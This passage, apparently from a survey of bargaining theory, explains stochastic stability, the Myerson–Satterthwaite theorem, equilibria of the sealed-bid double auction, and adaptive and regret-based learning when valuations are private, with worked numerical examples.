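Agastya (2003), in *Stochastic Stability In A Double Auction*, finds the same reversal in the buyer-seller problem with known reservation prices. The only change is that the price is now the bid with probability k and the ask with probability 1 − k. If payoffs are linear, k = 1/2 gives the same expected payoffs as trading at the midpoint.

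Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer and 0 to the seller, and the only possible prices are 4 and 6. There are two strict equilibria, one at each price, whatever the value of k. At k = 0.8, a seller who asks 4 from a buyer who bids 6 receives 5.6 on average. A seller used to a price of 6 therefore loses 0.4 on average by asking 4 when the buyer bids 6, and switches to asking 4 once mistaken low bids make up one eleventh of its sample. A buyer used to a price of 4 pays an extra 1.6 on average by bidding 6 when the seller asks 4, so it raises its bid only once mistaken high asks make up two sevenths of its sample. Since it takes more mistakes to leave the low price than the high one, rare mistakes select the low price. At k = 0.2 the two thresholds are swapped, and rare mistakes select the high price.

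With many possible prices, the stable price maximises the product of the buyer's payoff raised to the power k and the seller's payoff raised to the power 1 − k. If the two sides are equally risk-averse, the price lies a fraction 1 − k of the way from the seller's reservation price to the buyer's. At k = 0.8 the item sells for about 2, although the pricing rule gives the seller the better of the two named prices four times out of five. In equilibrium the bid equals the ask, so the seller never benefits from this rule, and its only lasting effect is on how readily each side gives way.

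Agastya also estimates how long selection takes. In his model, m pairs of traders bargain each round and respond to the previous round's prices, which are set in steps of 1/n. If a share p of the gain is worth p^α to whoever gets it, with α between 0 and 1, the waiting time grows roughly as 1/ε raised to the power mα/n. A smaller α means more risk aversion, which speeds up selection because cautious traders concede sooner. With 1,000 pairs and 100 price steps, a typical step toward the stable price requires about 8 mistakes when α is 0.8 and about 4 when it is 0.4. Agastya notes that the result fails if mistake rates vary between states, as Bergin and Lipman allow.

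### The contract game

In the demand game, an agent that asks for too little still gets what it asked for. Young's *Conventional Contracts* (1998) studies the stricter contract game, in which both sides must name the same contract or get nothing. For example, a landlord and a tenant who propose different crop shares get nothing, even if their claims add up to less than the harvest.

This change makes generous mistakes effective at upsetting a convention. Suppose a convention pays X an amount t and Y an amount f(t), and the most any contract could pay Y is B_Y. If a share p of the X population mistakenly proposes Y's favourite contract, Y earns pB_Y by accepting it and (1 − p)f(t) by keeping to the convention. Y switches when p reaches f(t)/(f(t) + B_Y). If Y makes the mistakes instead, X switches when the share reaches t/(t + B_X), where B_X is the most any contract could pay X. These two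 shares are equal at the convention that is hardest to leave, so each side gets the same fraction of its best possible payoff. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, proposed in 1975. Binmore, Samuelson and Young (2003), in *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models*, derived this solution for the contract game and the Nash solution for the demand game.

The two solutions can be far apart, as in an example with three contracts that pay the two sides (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1). The middle contract is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it gives each side a third of its highest payoff (12 of 36 and 20 of 60). Leaving it requires mistakes by a quarter of one population, compared with about 12 per cent for the first contract and 2 per cent for the third. The Nash solution is the first contract, whose payoffs have a product of 300, compared with 240 for the second and 36 for the third.

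No contract here is better than another for both sides, so none wastes anything the two could recover by agreement. If the payoffs are amounts of money, however, the middle contract has the lowest total, 32, compared with 65 and 37 for the other two. The claim that noise affects only who gets what requires the total to be the same under every contract.

### Mistakes with a purpose

Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, keep the three contracts from this example but change which mistakes agents make. They argue that people who break with a convention, such as workers who refuse the usual terms, do so to get a better deal. In their model, agents deviate only toward contracts that would give them more if everyone adopted those contracts. This rules out the generous mistakes behind the Kalai–Smorodinsky result, so one side can now move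 the other only by getting it to accept less.

When mistakes are intentional, the first contract, which is the Nash solution, becomes stochastically stable. Its tree has a resistance of 1.46, measured in shares of a population, against 1.50 for the middle contract. Every move between contracts also takes many more mistakes. The easiest move away from the first contract requires 75 per cent of a population to make mistakes at the same time, compared with 12 per cent before. When the possible contracts are close together, the required share is about half, because an agent must think that the new contract is roughly as likely to succeed as the old one. Whichever convention the agents reach first therefore lasts much longer.

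In some models, agents make a mistake less often the more they lose by it, as in log-linear learning and softmax exploration. Economists call this logit choice. Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, combine it with intentional mistakes in the contract game. An agent that strays loses its current payoff, so the side that earns less strays more often. About half of a population must stray to leave any convention, so the loss per mistake decides the outcome. The hardest convention to leave is the egalitarian solution, which gives the worse-off side the most and both sides equal payoffs.

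With logit choice but no restriction on the direction of mistakes, the contract game yields a new outcome, which Hwang and colleagues call the logit bargaining solution. Under this solution, a side can lose when its best possible payoff rises. For example, if each side can get at most 10 and the possible agreements lie on a straight line, each gets 5. If X's maximum rises to 11, X's payoff falls to about 4.7, because the higher maximum makes it easier to tempt X away from conventions that already favour it.

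The solution selected in the demand game depends less on the kind of mistake agents make. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2017), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, show that logit choice still selects the Nash solution there, and that only logit choice combined with intentional mistakes selects a different division, which is more equal than Nash's. The next table gives the selected solution for large, equally sized populations and finely spaced demands. The percentages are the risk-averse side's share in the earlier example, where u(x) = x and v(y) = √y.

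| Kind of mistake | Demand game | Contract game |
|---|---|---|
| All actions equally likely | Nash (33%) | Kalai–Smorodinsky (38%) |
| Equally likely, but only toward better terms | Nash (33%) | Nash (33%) |
| Logit, any action | Nash (33%) | Logit bargaining solution (38%) |
| Logit, only toward better terms | More equal than Nash (about 35%) | Egalitarian (38%) |

Three of the contract-game entries coincide at 38 per cent because the whole pie is worth 1 to each side. Rescaling one side's payoffs makes them differ. Suppose a designer doubles the risk-averse agent's rewards but leaves its softmax temperature unchanged. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky divisions do not change, because doubling all of an agent's payoffs affects neither its best replies nor the frequency of uniform mistakes. The egalitarian division equalises the new payoffs, so the agent's share of the pie falls from 38 to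 17 per cent.

Epsilon-greedy exploration corresponds to the first row of the table and softmax exploration to the third, because neither rule restricts exploration to better terms. People do seem to restrict their exploration this way. Hwang and colleagues had 100 participants in Hong Kong play a contract game in five sessions, each with two groups of ten over 200 periods. Participants saw what each contract would pay them but not what it would pay the other group, so their goals were fixed and private. More than 90 per cent of their choices were best replies, and every session settled on a convention. Of the 1,012 choices that were not best replies, 844 were for contracts that would pay the chooser at least as much as the best reply. Participants also deviated from the best reply more often when it paid little.

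Both patterns fit the last row of the table, which implies the egalitarian solution in the long run. But three sessions ended at the Nash contract, one at the egalitarian contract and one at the contract that both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and logit solutions select. Two hundred periods are far too few to observe repeated moves between conventions, so the experiment is evidence about how people make mistakes rather than about which convention lasts. In three pilot sessions, participants could see both sides' payoffs and settled on equal payoffs within a few periods, probably because they brought a norm of fairness with them.

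Group size also matters when mistakes are intentional. If each member deviates with probability 0.1, at least half of a group of 10 deviate together about once in 600 periods, while at least half of a group of 30 do so about once in 28 million. Since each group gains from the moves it starts, the smaller group has the advantage. In the demand game with linear payoffs, a group of 10 gets about three quarters of the pie when bargaining with a group of 30.

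This advantage can also sustain conventions that produce less in total than others. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) show that a convention that is both unequal and inefficient can be stochastically stable if mistakes are intentional enough and the disadvantaged group is large enough relative to the elite. The disadvantaged group would gain from a better convention, but too few of its members deviate at once to bring it about.

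## What efficiency can mean when valuations are private

When both sides' payoffs are fixed, bargaining agents can hope to capture the whole gain, as they do in every convention of the demand game. When valuations are private and redrawn, this may be impossible whatever the agents do and whatever rules they bargain under. Bargaining is first-best if every trade with a positive gain happens. It is second-best if it achieves the largest average total gain that any voluntary, self-financing procedure can achieve in equilibrium when each agent alone knows its valuation. If the first-best is impossible, agents at the second-best still miss some trades with a positive gain.

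### Why private valuations block good trades

Myerson (2007) gives an example small enough to check by hand in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. An item is worth 0 or 80 to its seller and 20 or 100 to a buyer, and all four pairings are equally likely. Trade would produce a gain in three of them. A mediator privately asks each side for its valuation and, if the buyer reports the higher one, arranges a sale at the midpoint of the two reports.

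Suppose the buyer reports honestly. If a seller that values the item at 0 also reports honestly, it sells at 10 to the low buyer and at 50 to the high one, for an average of 30. If it claims a valuation of 80, it sells only to the high buyer, but at 90, for an average of 45. The high buyer has the same incentive to understate its valuation. In one equilibrium of this procedure, the seller that values the item at 0 and the buyer that values it at 100 each misreport 60 per cent of the time, and fewer than half of the worthwhile trades happen.

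The mediator can remove the incentive to lie by making a liar risk losing the trade. Suppose it lets a seller who reports 80 trade with the high buyer only five times in six, at a price of 80, and lets a buyer who reports 20 trade with the seller at 0 equally often, at a price of 20. The seller at 0 then averages 33.3 whether it lies or not. If these trades always went ahead, it would average 35 by being honest and 40 by lying. The mediator must sometimes turn away a seller who truly values the item at 80, because otherwise the seller at 0 would also report 80. This plan loses one worthwhile trade in nine, and Myerson shows that no other plan loses fewer.

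This limit also applies to bargaining without a mediator, because an honest mediator could reproduce the outcomes of any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure. The mediator would ask both agents for their valuations and then carry out the offers that agents with those valuations would have made in that equilibrium. Neither agent could gain by lying, since it would only be choosing an offer that it could have made anyway. Economists call this the revelation principle.

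### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a general impossibility result for one buyer, one seller and one indivisible item. It has four conditions:

- The two valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval. The two intervals overlap, so either side may value the item more.
- Both agents are risk-neutral, and each one's payoff is its money plus the value of the item if it has it.
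- Trade is voluntary: an agent that knows its own valuation never expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the bargain adds money.

Under these conditions, no Bayesian equilibrium of any bargaining procedure is first-best.

The reason is easiest to see when each valuation is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A seller with valuation v_S can always imitate one whose valuation is higher by a small amount h. It would then sell just as often and at the same prices, but would gain h more from each sale than the seller it imitates. Honesty must earn it at least that much. Adding up these small differences from the highest valuation downward gives

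U_S(v_S) = U_S(1) + ∫ P_S(t) dt, with t running from v_S to 1,

where U_S is the seller's expected gain and P_S(t) is the probability that a seller with valuation t makes a sale. If every worthwhile trade happens, P_S(t) is 1 − t, and the seller must expect at least (1 − v_S)²/2. This averages 1/6 over all its possible valuations. The buyer must also receive an average of 1/6, so the two together need 1/3. But first-best trade creates an average gain of only 1/6. An outsider would have to contribute another 1/6 per meeting, as much as the trade itself is worth.

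Blocking the least valuable trades closes this gap. Suppose trade happens only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least d. The two agents then need (1 − d)³/3 between them, and trade creates (1 − d)²(1 + 2d)/6. These amounts are equal at d = 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other rule produces a higher total gain, so the second-best gain is 9/64, or 84 per cent of the first-best.

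Without these conditions, first-best trade may be possible. In the earlier example with a seller at 0 or 6 and a buyer at 4 or 10, the two-price equilibrium captures every worthwhile trade because there are gaps between the possible valuations. Myerson's example also has gaps but doesn't allow first-best trade, so with a few types, whether it is possible depends on the numbers. It can also depend on who owns the item at the start. If the agents in Myerson's example swap roles, so that the seller values the item at 20 or 100 and the buyer at 0 or 80, a fixed price of 50 is enough for first-best trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, relax the assumption that an agent's payoff is the sum of its money and its value for the item. They find that first-best trade is possible if an agent's willingness to pay rises with its wealth and its payoffs do not respond too strongly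 to its private information.

### The sealed-bid double auction

The buyer and seller in the opening example, who name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint, are taking part in a sealed-bid double auction. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied equilibria in which each side's offer rises with its valuation. With both valuations uniform between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the offers are linear:

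ask = (2/3)v_S + 1/4 and bid = (2/3)v_B + 1/12.

To see why the buyer's rule is a best reply, suppose a buyer raises its bid b slightly. It wins a few extra trades, each worth v_B − b, but pays half of the increase on every trade it already makes. Asks are evenly spread from 1/4 upward, so the two effects balance when v_B − b = (b − 1/4)/2. Solving for b gives the bidding rule above, and the same argument gives the seller's rule.

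The bid is at least as high as the ask only if v_B exceeds v_S by at least 1/4, which is the second-best rule. For example, a seller at 0.3 asks 0.45 and a buyer at 0.5 bids 0.42, so they miss a gain of 0.2. The agents miss 44 per cent of worthwhile trades in this equilibrium but only 16 per cent of the available gain, because every missed trade is worth less than 1/4. Sellers with valuations above 3/4 and buyers with valuations below 1/4 never trade. In the version given in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), these sellers and buyers name their true valuations.

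This match between the auction and the second-best is special to the uniform case. In *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) show that for almost all other beliefs about the partner's valuation, the equilibria they study fall short of the second-best.

Even in the uniform case, the auction has many worse equilibria. In the simplest of them, all trade takes place at a single price. If that price is 1/2, sellers with valuations up to 1/2 ask 1/2, buyers with valuations of at least 1/2 bid 1/2, and all others make offers that nobody accepts. A quarter of meetings end in a trade, and the average gain per trade is 1/2, so the expected gain per meeting is 1/8. Any other price p between 0 and 1 also gives an equilibrium, with an expected gain of p(1 − p)/2, so a price near 0 or 1 loses almost all the possible gains from trade. In the worst equilibrium,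 every buyer bids 0, every seller asks 1, and nobody trades.

Other equilibria have several prices. In one with two prices, sellers ask 0.4 if their valuation is below 0.3 and 0.6 if it is between 0.3 and 0.6, while buyers bid 0.6 if their valuation is above 0.7 and 0.4 if it is between 0.4 and 0.7.

| | Meetings that end in a trade | Average gain per meeting | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
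| First-best (not an equilibrium) | 50% | 0.167 | 100% |
| Linear offers | 28% | 0.141 | 84% |
| Two prices, 0.4 and 0.6 | 27% | 0.135 | 81% |
| Single price of 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 75% |
| Single price of 0.9 | 9% | 0.045 | 27% |
| No trade | 0% | 0 | 0% |

In all four equilibria with trade, the average gain is half the probability of trade. This follows from Myerson and Satterthwaite's condition for the uniform case, which requires the valuations of agents who trade to differ by at least 1/2 on average in any equilibrium of any voluntary procedure. Under first-best trade, they would differ by only 1/3 on average.

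In *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), Wolfgang Leininger, Peter Linhart and Roy Radner found two uncountably large families of these equilibria. In one, offers rise smoothly with the valuation, and in the other they rise in steps, as in the example with two prices. Efficiency ranges from second-best to zero, so an economist who knows only that the agents are in equilibrium can say almost nothing about how much they waste. They found a similar situation when valuations are independent but not uniform. In the 1987 version of *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, they called this "a strong indictment of the theory of equilibrium with incomplete information".

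Settling on a single price does limited harm if the price is sensible. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the first-best gain if the seller's median valuation is below the buyer's.

People seem to do better than the range of equilibria would suggest. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (Radner and Schotter, 1989) reports eight laboratory experiments in which subjects captured a large part of the available gains and made offers that broadly resembled the linear equilibrium. In two later experiments, reported in *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), subjects bargained for 50 rounds and also made offers close to the equilibrium of Chatterjee and Samuelson. These results don't show that trial and error alone leads to linear offers, because people may arrive with the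 habit of offering a little less than an item is worth to them, which a learning program that starts with random offers lacks.

### Ex ante, interim and ex post efficiency

Whether one equilibrium is better than another can depend on what the agents know when they compare the two. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) distinguishes three stages. Ex ante, an agent does not yet know its own valuation. At the interim stage, it knows its own but not its partner's. Ex post, everyone's valuation is known. At each stage, an outcome is efficient if no feasible alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. At the interim stage, an agent counts as a separate person for each valuation it might have. There are six concepts of efficiency in total, because at each stage feasibility can be defined with or without accounting for the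 agents' incentives to misreport their valuations.

First-best trade, in which the good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, is ex post efficient if incentives are ignored. No equilibrium of the uniform double auction achieves it. The linear equilibrium is ex ante efficient when incentives are taken into account, because no equilibrium of any voluntary, self-financing procedure yields higher expected total gains from trade.

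The single price of 1/2 fails even the interim test. A seller with valuation v_S expects to gain (3/4 − v_S)²/2 in the linear equilibrium if v_S is below 3/4, and (1/2 − v_S)/2 at the single price if v_S is below 1/2. Above these cutoffs, the seller gains nothing. For valuations up to 1/2, the linear equilibrium gives the seller (v_S − 1/4)²/2 more than the single price. A seller at 1/4 is indifferent, sellers at 3/4 or above earn nothing either way, and all other sellers prefer the linear equilibrium. The corresponding result holds for buyers, so no agent that knew its own valuation would have a reason to object to switching from the single price to the linear equilibrium.

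A lower total can still leave some types better off. At a single price of 0.7, the total is 0.105, but a seller with a valuation of 0.5 expects to gain 0.06, compared with 0.03 in the linear equilibrium.

Myerson's two-type example shows how an outcome can be interim efficient without being ex ante efficient. The mediator could offer the seller at 80 a price of 90 instead of 80, but would then have to reduce the probability of that trade from 5/6 to 5/8 to keep the seller at 0 honest. If it treats the buyer the same way, the seller at 80 expects 3.1 instead of nothing, and the seller at 0 expects 28.1 instead of 33.3. No plan improves on either one for every type, so both are interim efficient. Before learning its valuation, however, each agent expects 16.7 under the original plan and 15.6 under the new one, so only the original is ex ante efficient.

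The ex ante standard is natural for agents that meet many times with redrawn valuations, because each agent's long-run average covers all of its types. But efficiency at any stage does not guarantee that an arrangement will last. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which the agents may unanimously reject a rule that is efficient given their incentives.

### Does the no-trade equilibrium survive mistakes?

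In the no-trade equilibrium, nobody loses by making a different offer that also fails. Whether mistakes upset this equilibrium depends on which mistakes are most likely.

Suppose the possible prices are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Sellers intend to ask 1, but by mistake they ask 0 with a small probability δ and each of the other prices with probability δ². A buyer who bids 0 gets the item for nothing whenever a seller asks 0. If it bids 0.1 instead, it pays 0.05 more in those cases, which costs it 0.05δ on average. It also buys from sellers who ask 0.1, but this adds only δ²(v_B − 0.1). If δ is below 1/18, every buyer therefore does better by bidding 0 than 0.1, and higher bids are no better than 0 either. Likewise, asking 1 is best for every seller if buyers' mistakes are mainly bids of 1. The no-trade equilibrium is therefore trembling-hand perfect on this grid of prices.

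Now suppose that every mistaken ask has the same probability δ. Bidding 0 earns δv_B, and bidding 0.1 earns δ(v_B − 0.05) + δ(v_B − 0.1). Bidding 0.1 is better for every buyer with a valuation above 0.15, however small δ is. A buyer with a valuation of 0.5 does best by bidding 0.3, and one with a valuation of 1 does best by bidding 0.6. Epsilon-greedy exploration produces uniform mistakes like these, so most buyers have a reason to leave the no-trade equilibrium, and most sellers likewise have a reason to ask for less than 1.

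The mistakes that sustain the no-trade equilibrium are also the least plausible ones. When buyers bid 0, an ask of 0 gives the item away, while any other ask leaves it unsold. A softmax seller with accurate estimates would therefore ask 0 less often than any other price, unless it places no value on the item. But trembling-hand perfection allows such mistakes, as it did in the demand game. *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* reports that all the equilibria with step-shaped offers also pass the test, so the test rules out hardly any of the wasteful outcomes.

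## Selection by rare mistakes when valuations are private

Adaptive play can select among trembling-hand perfect equilibria. Jensen and colleagues extended adaptive play to private valuations and found that rare mistakes can select an inefficient equilibrium even when efficient ones exist.

### Adaptive play with a record for each type

The model has two large pools of players, one for each side of the game, and each player has a fixed type. In every round, one player from each pool takes part, and the probability that it has a given type never changes. The analysis is the same for two agents whose valuations are redrawn each round, as long as they respond only to past play and do not plan ahead. Each round follows the steps of adaptive play, mistakes included, with three changes:

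- Each type has its own record, which lists its last m actions. A player draws a random sample of k actions from the record of every type on the other side.
- The player knows how common each type is and weights its samples accordingly when it picks a best reply.
- After the round, everyone learns the types of both players as well as their actions. The new actions enter the records of those two types, and all other records stay as they were.

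The separate records are necessary because a round shows only what one type on each side did. Applying Young's original process to whole strategies would require players to observe what their partner would have done with a different valuation.

A convention is now a state in which each type's record contains a single repeated action, and that action is the type's only best reply. Every strict Bayesian equilibrium corresponds to exactly one convention. Without mistakes, the process is certain to end in a convention if two conditions hold. First, from every combination of actions, some series of switches must lead to a strict equilibrium, with one type at a time switching to its only best reply. Second, the samples must be small relative to the records, with k at most m/(L + 2), where L is the number of switches in the longest series needed. Resistance trees then identify the stochastically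 stable conventions, as they do when valuations are known.

### A game of Chicken with private stakes

Jensen and colleagues apply this process to the game of Chicken. A player who is tough against a cautious opponent wins its private stake, and the opponent gets nothing. Two tough players lose 1 each, and two cautious players get nothing. The row player's stake is 1/a or a, and the column player's is 1/b or b, where a and b are greater than 1. Each player's two possible stakes are equally likely. The game has three strict equilibria.

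| | Row, low stake | Row, high stake | Column, low stake | Column, high stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row tough | tough | tough | cautious | cautious |
| Column tough | cautious | cautious | tough | tough |
| Clash | cautious | tough | cautious | tough |

In the clash equilibrium, the opponent is tough half the time, so being tough earns (stake − 1)/2 on average. This is positive for a high stake and negative for a low one, so each type does best by following its rule.

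To see which equilibrium rare mistakes select, consider a high-stake column player. In both the row-tough and the clash equilibrium, high-stake rows are tough, and only low-stake rows act differently. If low-stake rows are cautious in a share c of its sample, being tough earns the column player

½(−1) + ½[cb − (1 − c)],

which is at least zero when c ≥ 2/(b + 1). In the row-tough equilibrium c is 0, so mistakes must fill a share 2/(b + 1) of the sample before the column player may turn tough. In the clash equilibrium c is 1, so mistakes must fill the remaining share, (b − 1)/(b + 1), before it may turn cautious.

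The same calculation for a low-stake row player gives a threshold of 2/(a + 1). It stays tough only if high-stake columns are tough in no more than that share of its sample. Once either of these two types has switched, the other can follow without further mistakes. The resistances are therefore

- from a coordinated equilibrium to the clash: k × min{2/(a + 1), 2/(b + 1)},
- from the clash to a coordinated equilibrium: k × min{(a − 1)/(a + 1), (b − 1)/(b + 1)}.

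Moving directly from one coordinated equilibrium to the other takes at least as many mistakes as moving to the clash. The selected equilibrium therefore depends only on whether entering or leaving the clash has the larger resistance. When (a − 1)(b − 1) is greater than 4, the clash is harder to leave than to enter and is the only stochastically stable outcome. When the product is below 4, both coordinated equilibria are stochastically stable, but only because the game is symmetric. A slight increase in one of the row player's stakes would select the row-tough equilibrium alone. The theorem requires k to be less than m/4 and large enough for rounding not to matter.

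| | a = b = 2 | a = b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes needed to leave coordination | 2k/3 | 2k/5 |
| Mistakes needed to leave the clash | k/3 | 3k/5 |
| Selected | Coordination | Clash |
| Average total payoff under coordination | 1.25 | 2.125 |
| Average total payoff in the clash equilibrium | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With samples of 30 and stakes of ¼ or 4, it takes 12 mistakes to leave the coordination equilibrium and 18 to leave the clash equilibrium. Under coordination, the tough side wins ¼ or 4, which averages 2.125, and the other side gets nothing. In the clash equilibrium, half the meetings pair a high stake with a low one and yield 4, a quarter yield −2, and a quarter yield nothing, for an average of 1.5.

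A wide gap between the stakes weakens coordination in two ways. A high-stake player on the cautious side has so much to gain from being tough that a few signs of caution from its opponent can make it switch. A low-stake player on the tough side gives way after a few tough replies because it has little to gain. In the clash equilibrium, each type already takes the action that suits its stake, so it takes more mistakes to change its behaviour.

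The clash loses a smaller share of the payoff from coordination as the gap between the stakes widens. When a = b, that share is (a + 1)/(a² + 1), which is 60 per cent when the stakes are ½ or 2, 29 per cent when they are ¼ or 4, and 11 per cent when they are 1/10 or 10. Rare mistakes select the clash only when a is greater than 3, so in the symmetric game they select it only when it loses less than 40 per cent.

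Coordination also falls short of the highest possible total. If the prize always went to the player with the higher stake, the average total at a = b = 4 would be 3.06. Under coordination, one side expects 2.125 and the other, which is always cautious, expects nothing. The cautious side does better in the clash equilibrium, where each side expects 0.75. Before they know their stakes, however, both players would prefer a coin toss between the two coordinated equilibria to the clash equilibrium, because the toss gives each of them an expected 1.06.

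### Buyers and sellers

Jensen and colleagues also studied a bargaining game in a 1997 working paper, revised in 2000. The game is a bilateral monopoly in which one buyer and one seller have private valuations, and it amounts to a simple sealed-bid double auction. They report that rare mistakes again select inefficient equilibria, in which some types fail to coordinate. Agastya found that when valuations are known, mistakes in a double auction determine only the price. The 2005 journal article by Jensen and colleagues covers only Chicken, but their chapter in the 2006 book *Institutions, Equilibria and Efficiency* includes the bargaining game. Schultz and Vind explain in the book that contributors wrote very short papers for the journal and complete versions for the book.

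Rare mistakes don't lead to waste in every bargaining game. In the earlier example with a seller at 0 or 6 and a buyer at 4 or 10, the efficient two-price equilibrium is the only strict one, and therefore the only convention. Agents can leave the wasteful one-price equilibrium without making any mistakes. The seller at 6 never trades there, so it may happen to ask 7 for many rounds. The buyer at 10 then earns 3.5 on average by bidding 7 and only 2.5 by bidding 5. The buyer at 4, which also never trades, may happen to bid 3. The seller at 0 then earns 4 on average by asking 3 and only 3 by asking 5, so it switches to 3 and play reaches the two-price equilibrium.

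Waste can persist if excluded agents would lose by making an offer that the other side accepts. Suppose the seller always values the item at 0, the buyer values it at 4 or 15 with equal probability, and the only possible prices are 1 and 9. There are two strict equilibria:

- At the low price, everyone names 1 and every meeting ends in a trade. The average gain is 9.5.
- At the high price, the seller asks 9 and the buyer at 15 bids 9. The buyer at 4 bids 1 and never trades, because bidding 9 would cost it more than the item is worth. The average gain is 7.5.

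When the seller asks the low price of 1, a buyer with valuation 15 earns 14 by bidding 1 and 10 by bidding 9. When the seller asks 9, the buyer earns nothing by bidding 1 and 6 by bidding 9. The buyer may raise its bid once mistaken asks of 9 make up two fifths of its sample. The seller may raise its ask once mistaken bids of 9 make up two fifths of its sample from buyers with valuation 15. For either side to leave the high price, mistakes must make up three fifths of the sample. With samples of 30, leaving the low price takes 12 mistakes and leaving the high price takes 18, so rare mistakes select the high price, which excludes the buyer with valuation 4.

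The result reverses if the high buyer values the item at 10 instead of 15. That buyer gains only 1 from a trade at the high price, so it lowers its bid once mistaken asks of 1 make up a fifth of its sample. Leaving the high price then takes 6 mistakes, and leaving the low price takes 12. The reversal occurs at a valuation of about 11.7. A buyer who values the item more loses more when a trade fails, so it gives in to high asks more readily, and in this game that leaves the other type of buyer worse off.

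The result also depends on how finely the agents can set prices. If any whole number were allowed, the excluded buyer would be indifferent among several losing bids and might bid 4 for a while. The seller would then earn 5.25 by asking 4 and 4.5 by asking 9, so it would start serving both buyers. The seller would still earn more from the high buyer alone only at prices above 12.

### When valuations stay hidden

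Jensen and colleagues regard the assumption that types are revealed as more fundamental than the assumption that players know how common each type is, because long records of types would also give players that knowledge. They defend revealing types partly by arguing that a player from a large pool takes part too rarely to gain from hiding its type afterwards. But two programs that bargain with each other every day can gain from hiding their types.

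If players observe only actions, a chance run of players of one type can move play away from the clash equilibrium. With stakes of ¼ or 4, half of the row players' actions in that equilibrium are cautious on average. If 80 per cent were cautious, a low-stake column player would do at least as well by being tough. About one in 1,400 samples of 30 actions contains that many cautious ones by chance. A long enough run of low-stake row players could fill the whole record with cautious actions. All column players would then become tough, all row players would learn to be cautious, and play would reach a coordinated equilibrium.

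Play cannot drift back, because under coordination all types on a side act alike. A run of one type therefore leaves the record unchanged, and only mistakes can upset the equilibrium. So when types stay hidden, vanishing mistakes select coordination in this game even if (a − 1)(b − 1) is greater than 4. This result describes the very long run, and drift can be extremely slow. With samples of 100 instead of 30, fewer than one sample in a billion would contain enough cautious actions for drift to occur.

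Hidden types can just as easily undermine an efficient equilibrium. Drift can destabilize any equilibrium in which types act differently, and efficient trade in bargaining often depends on such differences. In the two-price equilibrium, the seller with valuation 0 asks 3, but asking 7 is at least as good if 60 per cent or more of the bids in its sample are 7. This happens by chance in about 18 per cent of samples of 30. A result that assumes types are revealed is therefore a poor guide to bargaining programs that keep their valuations secret, and it could be wrong in either direction.

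Jensen and two co-authors had already studied learning from actions alone in a 2001 paper on signalling games, in which an informed player moves first and the other responds.

### Learning from regret

*Ex-Post Regret Learning in Games with Fixed and Random Matching* (Saran and Serrano, 2010) drops both assumptions. Its players have no beliefs about how common each type is and never learn anyone else's valuation. After each round, a player compares its payoff with what every other action would have earned against the same opposing actions. If another action would have earned more, the difference is the player's regret for not taking it. The player may switch only to actions it regrets not taking, and it sometimes keeps its current action despite regret.

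Under fixed matching, the same players face each other forever, so their private valuations stay the same. In the auctions and price competition that Saran and Serrano study, play is certain to settle at a Nash equilibrium of the game with the players' actual valuations, even though no player knows the others' valuations. The starting point influences which equilibrium they reach. Hon-Snir, Monderer and Sela obtained a related result in 1998 for repeated first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Under two other learning rules, the bidder with the highest valuation eventually wins and pays the second-highest valuation, which is an efficient outcome.

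In bilateral bargaining, a fixed pair that adjusts its offers only through regret may never trade. Suppose a seller who values the item at 4 starts by asking 12, and a buyer who values it at 10 starts by bidding 2. If only one of them changed its offer, the buyer would have to pay at least 12 or the seller would have to accept at most 2, so either would trade at a loss. Neither therefore has any regret or ever changes its offer, and they miss a joint gain of 6 every round. In adaptive play, agents choose at random among equally good offers, so they can escape this situation even without mistakes.

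Under random matching, the players in each round come from large pools. Regret learning then settles down only at an ex-post equilibrium, in which no player would change its action even after learning everyone's type. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, everyone bidding their own valuation is such an equilibrium. A first-price auction has no such equilibrium, so bidders keep finding that they paid too much or lost an auction they could have won, and play moves through almost every combination of strategies. This continues even when mistakes are vanishingly rare, because it doesn't depend on them.

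Saran and Serrano therefore study the case where the switches themselves become rare. They make the probability of a switch proportional to a small number raised to the power 1/regret, so that the largest regrets are by far the most likely to lead to switches. If the small number is 0.01, for example, regrets of 2, 1 and ½ lead to switches with probabilities in the ratio 1,000 to 100 to 1.

In the long run, each bidder in the first-price auction then bids half its valuation. A bidder with valuation v that bids x has a regret of almost x if it wins against bids near zero, because it could have won by paying almost nothing. If it loses to a bid just above its own, its regret is almost v − x. The larger of these two regrets is smallest at x = v/2, so the bidder is slowest to abandon that bid. Simulations by Saran and Serrano give similar results when switches are uncommon but not vanishingly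 rare. The outcome is efficient because the bidder with the highest valuation bids the most.

An earlier draft by Saran and Serrano (2007) also covers the double auction and describes the stable bid as the one that minimises the largest possible regret. In the midpoint auction with valuations between 0 and 1, this bid depends on which offers an agent considers possible. A buyer with valuation v_B that bids x can regret up to v_B − x when it misses a trade, and up to half the difference between x and the lowest possible ask when it trades.

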